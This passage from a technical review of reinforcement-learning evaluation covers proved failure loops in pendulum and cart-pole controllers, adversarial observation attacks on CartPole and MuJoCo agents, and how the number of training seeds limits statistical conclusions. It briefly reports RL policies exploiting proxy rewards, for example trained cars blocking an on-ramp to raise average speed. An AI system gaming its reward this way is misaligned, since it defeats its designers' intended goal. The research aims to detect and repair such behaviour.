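$$Z_0 + Z_2 < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{Y}{1 - Z_0 - Z_2} \le r^*,$$

then T pulls nearby points together, and a standard theorem guarantees exactly one loop within that radius. For example, if Y is 10⁻¹² and Z₀ + Z₂ is 0.5, an exact loop lies within about 2 × 10⁻¹² of the computed one.

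### Pendulums that never settle

The training simulator calculates the pendulum's new velocity first and uses it to update the angle. The researchers also tested a simulator that updates the angle with the old velocity, a method called explicit Euler. Both simulators use steps of 0.05 seconds. The means below come from 100 ordinary episodes, and the worst returns come from searches over 1,000-step episodes.

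| Controller | Mean return, training simulator | Mean return, explicit Euler | Worst return found, training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 |
| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −927 |
| Landajuela formula | −150 | −703 | −874 |
| Fitted formula, two tunings | −207 and −165 | −604 and −659 | −9,870 |

For the fitted formula with a mean of −207, Cyranka and colleagues proved that bad loops exist in the training simulator itself. In these loops, the pendulum spins around once every 1.75 to 1.9 seconds, never stops upright, and loses at least 0.18 points at every step.

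The −9,870 return is less alarming than it looks. It equals −1,000π², the return of a pendulum that hangs motionless for 1,000 steps. The formula gives no torque at that exact position, but one of the fitted formulas still got the pendulum upright in about ten seconds from starting states that matched it to five decimal places.

A shorter formula has a more serious failure. When the pendulum started almost at rest, well away from the bottom, the formula scored −7,483 over 1,000 steps in the training simulator. A loss of about 7.5 points per step corresponds to a pendulum stuck about 23 degrees from straight down, where holding it in place takes almost all the motor's strength.

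### Carts that run away

In the second task, a cart has to swing a hanging pole up and balance it. The reward at each step is cos θ, and an episode normally ends after 500 steps or when the cart leaves its track. For the search, the researchers removed the track limit, ran 2,000 steps and added a penalty for speed:

$$p = -\cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2,$$

where v is the cart's velocity. A pole that stood upright and motionless throughout would score −2,000. The training simulator for this task uses explicit Euler with steps of 0.01 seconds, and the alternative updates velocity first.

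| Controller | Mean return, training simulator | Worst penalty, training simulator | Worst penalty, velocity first | Worst penalty, velocity first, half the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 383 | −227 | −307 | 396,075 |
| 25-neuron network | 333 | 521 | 2,684,697 | 798,442 |
| Fitted formula | 334 | 29,878 | 41,447 | 11,204 |

In one of the formula's bad runs, the pole settles almost upright while the cart keeps accelerating. The total penalty of 37,746 implies a typical speed of around six metres per second. As with the drifting cart in CartPole, the original reward without the track limit would be close to its maximum once the pole was up, but the speed penalty reveals the cart's motion.

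The researchers proved lower bounds on many of these penalties. One theorem gives a bound of 2.66 × 10⁵ for the formula in the training simulator, but the appendix lists 26,674, so the theorem's figure appears to be ten times too high. For the deep network, the ranges in the interval calculations widened too quickly to prove a bound on its bad runs. However, they proved that the network has periodic orbits, which they believe was the first such proof for a deep network controller. In those orbits, the pole wobbles by only about three degrees around upright, and the mean penalty is close to the ideal −1 per step.

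Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers have more persistent bad solutions. The pendulum results support this, since the search found no stable bad loops for the deep network and many for the formulas. The cart-pole results are less clear, because the 25-neuron network had the largest penalty, and halving the time step raised the deep network's worst penalty from −307 to 396,075. The study also used only one deep network per task, and the formulas it fitted had lower mean returns, so some of their failures may come from generally weaker control.

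### What the proofs leave open

A proof can establish that a pendulum will spin forever, which no number of simulated episodes could do, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The proved loops are stable, so runs that start near them stay close, but the theorems don't measure how large that set of starting states is. Several of the bad pendulum runs also start at almost 8 radians per second, the simulator's speed limit, whereas Gymnasium's standard pendulum starts at no more than 1. Estimating a failure rate would require random sampling or a corrected search like the one Uesato and colleagues used.

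Each proof also applies to only one numerical method and time step. For some loops, the researchers could prove existence only at a step slightly different from the intended one. The Landajuela formula balanced the pendulum in all 100 simulations they plotted for the training simulator, but the researchers proved that it has bad loops at finer time steps. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the pendulum takes 1.66 seconds per turn under explicit Euler and 2.02 when the method updates velocity first. With steps of 0.001 seconds, the times are 1.84 and 1.87. Because the two times converge as the step shrinks, they suggest that a pendulum moving in continuous time would also have such a loop, and that the training simulator was too coarse to show it.

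Returns at different time steps are not directly comparable, because halving the step doubles the number of rewards in the same simulated time. When the step was halved, the deep network's mean pendulum return fell from −149 to −298 with no sign of worse control.

Proving that no bad starting state exists is harder. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that finding one failure is the logical opposite of ruling out all failures, but requires fewer assumptions about the system. To rule out failures in a region, researchers usually look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling along every path towards the target. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does this for an inverted pendulum controlled by a small network, checking a central region first and then adding rings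 around it.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves stability for the exact continuous equations, which avoids the time-step problem. It also shows that checking this kind of certificate is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A successful proof is better evidence than a high retention ratio that a controller does its task, but it covers only the chosen region and the equations in the model.

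### False observations

An adversary can also change what the agent observes without changing the machine. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, point out that attacking a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary observes the true state, chooses a false observation within a set limit, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A perfect adversary would find the policy's worst case, but a trained one may not.

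They tested this adversary against agents trained with PPO, including some with an added penalty for changing their actions when an observation changes slightly. The figures are mean returns over 50 episodes.

| Robot and training | No attack | Random noise | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, standard | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah, standard | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |
| Walker2d, standard | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
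| Walker2d, with the added penalty | 4,487 | 4,867 | 2,908 |

The standard Ant policy keeps 93% of its return under random noise, but the learned adversary makes it walk backwards with errors no larger than those in the noise.

### Five CartPole seeds

In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply similar attacks to CartPole. An attack can change each of the four observed numbers by up to 0.05 at every step. For the pole's angle, that is about 2.9 degrees, almost a quarter of the tilt that ends an episode.

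The study compares three agents. The plain agent takes the action with the highest predicted value for the state it observes. The pessimistic agent tracks a box of states that could be the true one, given its observations and past actions. It computes each action's lowest predicted value over 16 points in the box, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The third agent, PB-GT, collects its training data with the pessimistic rule but otherwise learns and acts like the plain agent.

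Each cell below gives the mean return under no attack, random noise, a search attack, and a learned attacker. The search attack tries 32 false observations at each step and uses the one that leads to the action with the lowest predicted value in the true state.

| Seed | Plain | Pessimistic | PB-GT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 / 215 / 287 / 234 | 500 / 500 / 500 / 500 | 464 / 74 / 136 / 56 |
| 1 | 500 / 152 / 259 / 26 | 500 / 500 / 500 / 500* | 500 / 15 / 50 / 376 |
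| 2 | 500 / 500 / 500 / 500* | 500 / 500 / 500 / 500* | 500 / 287 / 70 / 500 |
| 3 | 500 / 116 / 62 / 406 | 500 / 500 / 500 / 500 | 500 / 259 / 153 / 257 |
| 4 | 500 / 471 / 393 / 335 | 500 / 417 / 295 / 100 | 128 / 23 / 259 / 105 |
| Mean | 500 / 291 / 300 / 300 | 500 / 484 / 459 / 420 | 418 / 131 / 134 / 259 |

*The attacker never ended an episode during its training.

The pessimistic agent has the best mean under every attack, but it does better than the plain agent only on seeds 0, 1 and 3. It ties on seed 2 and does worse on seed 4. PB-GT loses most of its return under random noise, so training on attacked observations did not make it robust.

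When Venkatesh and colleagues applied the pessimistic rule to the plain agent's unchanged network, it scored 500 on every seed under both random noise and the search attack. The protection therefore comes from the rule itself, and the extra training may have made seed 4 worse. The rule uses the exact physics and the maximum size of the error, which a real controller might not have. With the rule, each decision takes about 34 times as long.

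### When an attack fails

The asterisks mark results that Venkatesh and colleagues call "vacuous", meaning that the attacker never made an episode end during its own training. CartPole gives the same reward at every step until the episode ends, so such an attacker cannot learn which false observations help. A score of 500 against it is very little evidence that the policy is robust.

Their first learned attacker was rewarded only for reducing the agent's return, and it was vacuous against the pessimistic agent on four of the five seeds. On seed 4, it ended some episodes in training, but the agent still scored 500 in the test. The researchers then gave the attacker a reward that grew with the pole's angle and the cart's distance from the centre. This second attacker, shown in the table, cut the same policy's score to 100.

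Even an exhaustive search can be a weak attack if it looks only one step ahead. In a smaller test with two seeds, errors of up to 0.10 affected only the pole's angle and angular velocity. One attack tried nine combinations of errors at every step and chose the one that led to the action with the lowest predicted value. The plain agent still scored 500. A second attack held each combination fixed for a whole episode, and the worst of the nine reduced the score to 10.6. A constant error probably does more damage because it keeps pushing the agent's corrections the same way.

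The attacker's knowledge can also matter. On a small grid task, the pessimistic agent averaged −159 against attackers that could not observe its set of possible states and −435 against attackers that could.

### Returns that rise under attack

Some policies score higher when perturbed. The score of PB-GT on seed 4 rises from 128 to 259 under the search attack, a retention ratio of 2.0, but falls to 23 under random noise, a ratio of 0.18. The policy was already failing, so the higher score is not a sign of robustness. On a continuous version of the grid task, the pessimistic agent's mean rises from 3.67 to 4.37 under random noise, a ratio of 1.19. That gain is small compared with the standard deviation between seeds, which was 2.11 without noise.

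The Walker2d policy with the added penalty has a ratio of 1.08 under random noise and 0.65 against the learned adversary. A tester who used only random noise would conclude that disturbance does not harm the policy.

On the original grid, the pessimistic agent averages −687 with no attack and −435 against the better-informed attackers. Without an attack, it is so cautious that about 70% of its episodes run to the 1,000-step limit. The defence can therefore reduce the score more than the attack it was meant to stop. Mohan and colleagues found the same with some common defences when they tested 192 combinations of attack and defence on other tasks.

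### Why a worst case is not yet exploitation

A bad starting state or a successful attack shows that a policy is brittle, but not that it was exploiting its reward, because in most of these failures the reward falls too. The stuck pendulum loses points at every step, and the Ant that walks backwards earns a negative return. By contrast, training in the learned simulator that Singh studied produced policies that earned high imagined returns but could not walk in the physics simulation.

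The runaway cart comes closer to exploitation, because the pole stays up and the controller keeps earning reward. But the normal task ends when the cart leaves the track, so running away earned no extra reward in training.

A search could look for exploitation directly by maximising the gap between the proxy return and the true return. On CartPole, this search would find the drifting cart, whereas a search for the lowest return would find a dropped pole.

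## What happens when the same experiment is run with more seeds

In Venkatesh and colleagues' CartPole attacks, a researcher who trained only on seed 4 would have concluded that the pessimistic defence was harmful. Several teams have repeated the same training many times to measure how much results depend on the seed.

### Ten identical runs on HalfCheetah

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curve. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. This p-value means that a gap at least this large would occur 0.16% of the time if the groups differed only by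 seed. Because the groups did differ only by seed, the result was a false positive.

A false alarm like this can occur when some runs learn a good gait, others get stuck with a poor one, and the split happens to separate them. Suppose ten runs end with returns of 600, 700, 800, 900, 1,000, 1,900, 2,000, 2,100, 2,200 and 2,300, and we compare groups of them using ordinary t-tests.

| First group | Second group | Means | t | p |
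|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five lowest | The five highest | 800 and 2,100 | −13.0 | about 0.000001 |
| 600, 800, 1,000, 2,000, 2,200 | The other five | 1,320 and 1,580 | −0.56 | 0.59 |

There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. With these returns, seven of these splits (5.6%) give a p-value below 0.05, which is close to the test's intended false-alarm rate of 5%. Only the split in the first row gives a p-value as low as 0.0016.

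One split is therefore weak evidence. It shows that two averages of five runs can look like different algorithms, but not how often this happens. The result is unusual if Henderson and colleagues split the runs at random, and the p-value would mean very little if they had chosen the split after looking at the curves. The test result is also hard to interpret because they averaged it over the whole training curve. A t of −9.09 from two groups of five would normally give a p-value below 0.001, so the published t and p are probably separate averages. Successive points on a curve also add little independent evidence because they come from the same ten runs.

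Their 95% confidence intervals for the mean return of other algorithms and tasks, each calculated from five runs, are more informative. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true mean. On HalfCheetah, PPO averaged 3,043, with an interval from 1,920 to 4,165. The interval for TRPO extended about 4% either side of the mean on Hopper and Walker2d, 19% on HalfCheetah and 34% on Swimmer. For DDPG, another standard algorithm, it extended 54% on Hopper. Whether five seeds are enough therefore depends on both the algorithm and the task.

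Henderson and colleagues also criticise training many policies and reporting only the best few. In the invented example, the five best of the ten runs average 2,100, while all ten average 1,450.

More seeds would not remove every source of disagreement between results. When the same team ran three published implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, with networks of the same size, the mean returns were 1,939, 834 and 205. Running one implementation with a hundred seeds would give a precise average for that code but no information about the other two.

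### A hundred runs on Atari

Measuring how often small samples mislead requires training many policies and drawing small samples from them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) did this for five algorithms on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games that allows the agent only two to three hours of play on each. Because these are not control tasks, the sizes of the errors they found may not carry over to CartPole or Hopper, but the method would work there too.

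The team trained each algorithm 100 times on every game, scored each trained policy on 100 episodes, and rescaled the scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. The usual summary on this benchmark is the median of the mean scores on the 26 games. For each algorithm, the team drew as many runs as its original publication had used, calculated this median, and repeated the process 100,000 times. The publications had used five runs for three of the algorithms, ten for another and 20 for the last.

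The medians varied widely from draw to draw, and several published figures were far from the average of the draws. OTR had a better published score than DER, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be the better algorithm. It took 50 to 100 runs to get a reasonably narrow interval for the median, well above the 20 or 30 that researchers often assume are enough.

Small samples also shifted the median in a consistent direction. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the one with 100 runs, and SPR's advantage over one of its rivals was 0.08. Noise in each game's mean can change which games fall in the middle of the ranking, so the errors do not cancel out even when many teams each use five runs.

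In another test, Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a known percentage. Using medians, they needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. When they did not change the copy's scores, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

Some of the published differences came from how studies scored the algorithms, which running more seeds cannot correct. The CURL paper reported the best score reached, whereas other teams reported the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result.

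The word "seed" is slightly misleading, because two runs with the same seed can end differently when some calculations on the graphics processor vary from run to run. Statistically, the number of independent training runs matters, whether or not each has its own seed.

### Three seeds and twenty in safe control

The control tasks in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the subject of reward exploitation. Simulated robots earn reward for a task, such as pushing a block to a goal, and accumulate a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, such as entering a hazard. The researchers call a policy safe if its cost stays below 25 per episode. A policy that earns a high reward by ignoring the hazards is easy to spot because its cost is also high. In one task, for example, ordinary PPO circled outside the permitted area for an entire episode.

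They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, or 1,280 runs in all. For each combination, they calculated the 95% confidence interval for the mean final score and expressed its half-width as a percentage of that mean:

$$\text{relative half-width} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{half-width of the 95\% interval}}{\text{mean final score across seeds}}.$$

If a set of runs averages 200 and the interval is 150 to 250, the interval extends 25% of the average to either side. Averaged over the tasks, this percentage was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it fell only slowly after that.

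These percentages are averages over all eight algorithms and over both reward and cost. They measure how precisely the runs estimate one algorithm's average, not how much individual runs differ or how well the experiment can distinguish two algorithms. Because the uncertainty is divided by the mean, a small mean inflates the percentage. In a side experiment, one method had an average cost of 0.4, so an uncertainty of 0.2 would count as 50%, even though the cost would be far below the limit of 25.

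Much of the early narrowing comes from the larger sample alone. If the spread between runs stayed the same, a standard t-interval from five seeds would be half as wide as one from three and about a seventh as wide as one from two. Going from ten seeds to 20 should narrow it by a third. On the hardest tasks this does not seem to have happened, since the figure was around 30% with both ten and 20 seeds. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to occasional runs in which the agent never learns a useful policy. Each new failure widens the spread and offsets the benefit of the larger sample.

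Failures of this kind can make an estimate from a few runs look more certain than one from many. On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and later runs did not. Suppose a method usually scores about 100 but fails in one run out of five, scoring 10. The first three runs score 95, 100 and 105, which gives a mean of 100 and an interval from 88 to 112. Twenty runs with four failures give a mean of 82 and an interval from about 65 to 99. The first three runs show no sign of the failures, and their interval excludes the true average of 82.

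At a 20% failure rate, three runs have a 51% chance of containing no failures. The chance is 11% with ten runs and about 1% with 20.

Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main results because the average interval narrows slowly beyond five. Ten is a sensible number for comparing typical performance. But if one policy in ten exploits its reward, the average interval is a poor guide to how many seeds a study needs, because the researchers are looking for that rare policy.

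Here too, settings can matter more than the number of seeds. On Point Push, three methods earned rewards between 25 and 34 when the PPO setting that limits how far each update can change the policy was 0.3. Lowering it to 0.1 raised their rewards to about 81, ahead of a method that had previously beaten them. Running ten seeds at the original setting would have given a precise but misleading ranking.

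### Adding seeds to a study of reward exploitation

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) later added seeds to an experiment on reward exploitation. Their method starts with a flawed proxy reward and learns a correction to it. Each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, pairs that policy's episodes with episodes from a reference policy, and collects judgments of which episode in each pair is better. In the experiments, a program made these judgments from the true reward, with some random error.

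The tests of the method covered traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. Each has a known true reward and a proxy reward that is easy to exploit. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards high average speed, and the trained cars block the on-ramp so that slower traffic cannot join the motorway.

The original comparison used three seeds, and the researchers then ran their method and four rivals with six more. For each seed, they repeated the whole procedure, including the simulated answers. With nine seeds, their method significantly outperformed every rival in at least one round on the lockdown, insulin and tomato tasks. It did not significantly outperform all of them in traffic control, which fits the original finding that one rival matched it there in the early rounds. No rival significantly outperformed it on any task after the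 first round of answers.

The main conclusion therefore held, though a significant lead in "at least one" round is a lenient standard when there are several rounds. In every round from the second on, the method's average was at least as high as every competing method's on all four tasks, which is more convincing.

The claims about later rounds are less well supported. Because computing power was limited, the runs with extra seeds lasted fewer rounds on every task except the gridworld. For traffic, lockdowns and insulin, the claims about final performance and long-run stability still rest on the original three seeds.

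The choice of average matters too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the interquartile mean, which here drops the two best and two worst of the nine seeds. This sensibly keeps a few extreme runs from dominating the result, but it would also have hidden the failure if the correction had left policies that exploited the reward badly on two seeds.

They also kept the corrected reward and trained new policies on it from scratch, with three seeds. This would reveal whether the correction suited only the policy that was learning alongside it. The new policies reached nearly the best possible true return in traffic, lockdowns and insulin dosing. However, the insulin policies got worse with much longer training, so a reward that appears repaired after one amount of training may not stay repaired.

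### How many seeds robustness studies use

Studies of perturbation mostly use fewer seeds than these. For Robust-Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues typically used three seeds for tasks with a single agent and five for tasks with several agents, where results vary more. They describe this as a compromise between rigour and the amount of computing needed, and plan to add more seeds.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, used five training seeds and 20 evaluation episodes per condition. Their benchmark covers 273 perturbation settings, but they trained each policy once and then tested it under many settings, so every result for one algorithm on one task comes from the same five policies. A single fragile policy can therefore lower the algorithm's score under dozens of settings at once.

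Chen and colleagues' averages across algorithms are more reliable than their rankings of individual methods. On average, the methods designed for robustness scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. These averages combine 14 robust and six standard algorithms across several tasks, so they are based on many more than five policies. The rankings, which name the method that performs best under each kind of change, depend on far fewer policies and could more easily change with new seeds.

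The number of seeds varies a good deal in other recent work. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots returns on cart-pole and pendulum tasks as the physics changes, using five runs per method. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) is unusually thorough, with 20 seeds on six walking and running tasks and tests under changed mass, changed gravity and noise. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) uses ten seeds on each of six altered versions of CartPole and of a similar pendulum task, but its agents train from scratch in every version, so it does not measure retention.

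Computing time is a good reason to use few seeds on large benchmarks, but a much weaker one on small control tasks. Agarwal and colleagues report that five runs on each of the 50 or so games in the full Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 days of processor time. CRAX runs its simulations on a graphics processor, and a full PPO run on its robot-arm task takes 13 minutes, so 20 seeds would take less than four and a half hours. The whole CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one processor, compared with an estimated year or so on the older benchmark it builds on.

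### The missing measurement

The repeated-run studies by Henderson et al., Agarwal et al. and Tomilin et al. all measured variation between seeds in the environment where the policies were trained. Interpreting a perturbation test requires knowing how much policies from different seeds vary after the environment changes. No published study seems to have measured this with many seeds and compared it with the variation in the unchanged environment.

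The CartPole results of Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that scores can vary much more across seeds under perturbation than without it. Their plain agent scored 500 on all five seeds with no disturbance, but between 116 and 500 under random sensor noise. By the measure that Tomilin and colleagues use, with a standard t-interval, the uncertainty rises from 0% to about 78% of the mean. The interval runs from 65 to 516, and its upper end is above the highest possible score, so the formula fits these numbers badly. The raw scores still show that the five policies responded very differently to the noise.

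CartPole's 500-step cap may have hidden existing differences between policies. Training probably contributes too, because it barely constrains how a policy acts in states it never reaches. Two policies can balance the pole equally well from ordinary positions but react differently when a perturbation tilts it to an angle neither has encountered.

The variation between seeds probably doesn't keep growing as the change gets stronger. If the motor has almost no power, every policy drops the pole within a few dozen steps and the scores become similar again. Seeds would then matter most under moderate changes, where some policies still cope and others fail. Robustness studies also tend to focus on these changes. This pattern is a guess, but checking it would take little extra computation once the policies are trained. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning* used 20 seeds per task, which would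 be enough for a first estimate if the researchers published each policy's return at every size of disturbance.

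## What a few seeds and a few tasks can support

Standard statistical formulas show that a study with three to five seeds per method can reliably detect only very large differences between methods, and that it provides almost no evidence about how rarely a policy exploits its reward.

### Intervals from a few seeds

Suppose a researcher trains n policies with different seeds. Their scores have a mean R̄ and a standard deviation s, which measures the spread between seeds. The usual 95% confidence interval for the method's true mean is

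$$\bar R \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The fraction s/√n is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured mean and the true one. The multiplier t accounts for s being estimated from the same few runs. It is 4.30 for three seeds, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of seeds grows. If returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1,000, the interval extends about 2,480 on either side of the mean with three seeds, 1,240 with five and 720 with ten.

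Some researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval by multiplying the standard error by 1.96, however few runs they have. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives that multiplier while discussing studies with few seeds. If scores are normally distributed, an interval built this way contains the true mean only 81% of the time with three seeds and 88% with five.

Even the correct multiplier relies on the scores being roughly normal, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they are often skewed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from PuddleWorld, a small navigation task in which about 5% of the DQN agents scored very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of the bad ones. In one such sample, four kinds of interval missed the true mean, and a more cautious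 kind contained it but covered most of the possible range. It took about 20 runs to get accurate intervals from resampling the data, and 30 to estimate the mean well.

A capped score causes a different problem. If five CartPole policies all score 500, s is zero and the interval runs from 500 to 500, as if the sixth policy were certain to score 500 too. Counting successes and failures avoids this. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained 50 seeds and used the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions. When none of n policies shows some behaviour, such as exploiting its reward, the upper end of that interval is

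$$\frac{3.84}{n + 3.84}.$$

If none of the trained policies exploits its reward, the true rate of exploitation could still be as high as 56% with three seeds, 43% with five, 28% with ten and 7% with 50.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real difference. To compare two methods whose true means differ by Δ, when each varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, a researcher needs roughly

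$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds for each method. For the usual 5% false-alarm rate, z_α is 1.96, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.84. The formula then reduces to about 16 times σ²/Δ². Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, worked through a case on HalfCheetah. They compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network's weights. Five seeds of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The gap of 1,382 looks large, but Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spreads, gave p = 0.10. Averaging the two variances gives σ of about 1,179, so the formula asks for

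$$\frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 1{,}179^2}{1{,}382^2} \approx 11.4,$$

or 12 seeds per method. Colas and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only and needs slightly fewer seeds. By their calculation, an experiment with five seeds would miss a true gap of this size 51% of the time, and one with ten seeds would miss it 19% of the time. They then ran ten seeds of each and found means of 3,690 and 5,323. They report p = 0.0037. Their means and standard deviations imply about 0.011 for a two-sided test, which is still significant.

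The next table turns the calculation round and gives the smallest true gap that a two-sided t-test would detect 80% of the time.

| Seeds per method | t multiplier for one mean | Half-width of interval, in standard deviations | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

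Real differences between good algorithms are often smaller than the gaps in the first two rows. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares 192 training runs each of SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah and finds a gap of 0.93 standard deviations in favour of SAC. It estimates, by drawing small samples from these runs, that tests of the mean need 10 to 15 seeds per method to detect this gap. The formula gives 19, so it is only a guide when scores aren't normally distributed.

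The standard deviation usually comes from a small pilot study, which can badly underestimate it. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?*, the true standard deviation is 1 and a researcher needs 17 seeds per method to detect a gap of 0.9. If a five-seed pilot estimates the standard deviation at 0.6, a plausible error, the formula gives only seven seeds per method. Colas and colleagues recommend using at least 20 seeds in the pilot and then running more seeds than the formula gives.

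Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 new defences, ten of which work, and each experiment has 50% power. They will find about five of the ten, and about 4.5 of the 90 useless defences will also pass at the 5% level, so almost half of the apparent successes are false. Low power also exaggerates the benefits of the working defences that pass. With three seeds per method, a t-test gives p below 0.05 only if the measured gap is at least 2.3 times the measured standard deviation. A defence with a true benefit of one standard deviation will usually fail that test, and when it passes, its measured benefit in standard deviations will be more than twice its true benefit.

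### The smallest p-value an experiment can give

A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. It reassigns the method labels to the runs in every possible way and counts how many assignments give a gap at least as large as the observed one. With three seeds per method, there are 20 assignments. Even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the observed assignment and its mirror image both count, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and no result can be significant at the 5% level by this test. With five seeds per method, there are 252 assignments, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

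A sign test across tasks has a similar limit. It uses only which method won on each task. If two methods were equally good, one of them would win all four tasks with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Getting below 0.05 requires six wins out of six.

A t-test can give a much smaller p-value from three seeds, but the extra confidence comes from assuming that the scores are normally distributed, which three runs are too few to check.

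### Why a retention ratio is less certain than a return

A retention ratio divides one estimated mean by another, so it carries the error of both. The delta method, a standard approximation, gives its standard error. Write r for the ratio, and e₀ and e_δ for the standard errors of the nominal and perturbed means, each as a fraction of its mean. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}(r) \approx r\,\sqrt{e_0^2 + e_\delta^2 - 2\rho\, e_0\, e_\delta},$$

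where ρ is the correlation between the two returns across seeds. If different, unrelated policies produced the two means, ρ is zero.

The table uses results from *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a method that greatly reduces falls during training by letting a separate controller take over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. On HalfCheetah with ten seeds, the mean return (± standard deviation) was 4,609 ± 1,062 without action noise, and 4,212 ± 587 and 2,813 ± 981 at two levels of noise. The table treats the groups as independent and uses the t multiplier for n − 1 degrees of freedom. Its last row uses the same means and standard deviations as if they came from three seeds.

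| | Noise level with mean 4,212 | Noise level with mean 2,813 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the return without noise | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Standard error of the return under noise | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| Standard error of the ratio | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| 95% interval for the ratio, ten seeds | 0.74 to 1.09 | 0.43 to 0.79 |
| 95% interval for the ratio, if three seeds | 0.30 to 1.53 | −0.02 to 1.24 |

In the middle column, dividing by the return without noise nearly doubles the relative error. With ten seeds, the ratio of 0.91 is compatible with no loss, while the ratio of 0.61 shows a clear loss. With three seeds, the interval for 0.61 also includes one, so an apparent loss of 39% could be chance. The table uses a cautious multiplier, but the interval still includes one, running from 0.20 to 1.02, with a multiplier of 2.78, the smallest that a standard two-sample analysis of three seeds against three would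 use. The negative lower limit in the table is a sign that the approximation is breaking down. Calculating the interval for the logarithm of the ratio and converting back prevents negative limits.

These are not retention ratios in the strict sense, because Daneshmand and colleagues trained new agents at each noise level.

Pairing the scores by seed could narrow the intervals. If the correlation ρ between scores with and without noise were 0.5, the ten-seed interval for the larger drop would shrink from 0.43–0.79 to 0.48–0.74. For agents trained separately, the correlation may be much weaker. Agarwal and colleagues trained the same algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because some calculations on graphics processors vary from run to run. Patterson and colleagues describe another cause. If the network and the environment share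 one random number generator, networks of different sizes draw different amounts from it, so the agents begin from different starting states. They recommend separate seeds for the network and the environment.

In a frozen-policy test, each policy has a score before the change and a score after it, so the scores are naturally paired. Researchers should use this pairing, but it does not always narrow the interval. If the policies with the best nominal scores are the most finely tuned and lose the most, the correlation ρ between the two scores can be negative, which makes the interval wider than it would be without pairing.

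### Episodes and perturbation levels are not extra seeds

Testing five policies on 100 episodes each gives 500 returns, and it is tempting to put n = 500 into the formula. The correct standard error for k policies with m episodes each is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{k\,m}}.$$

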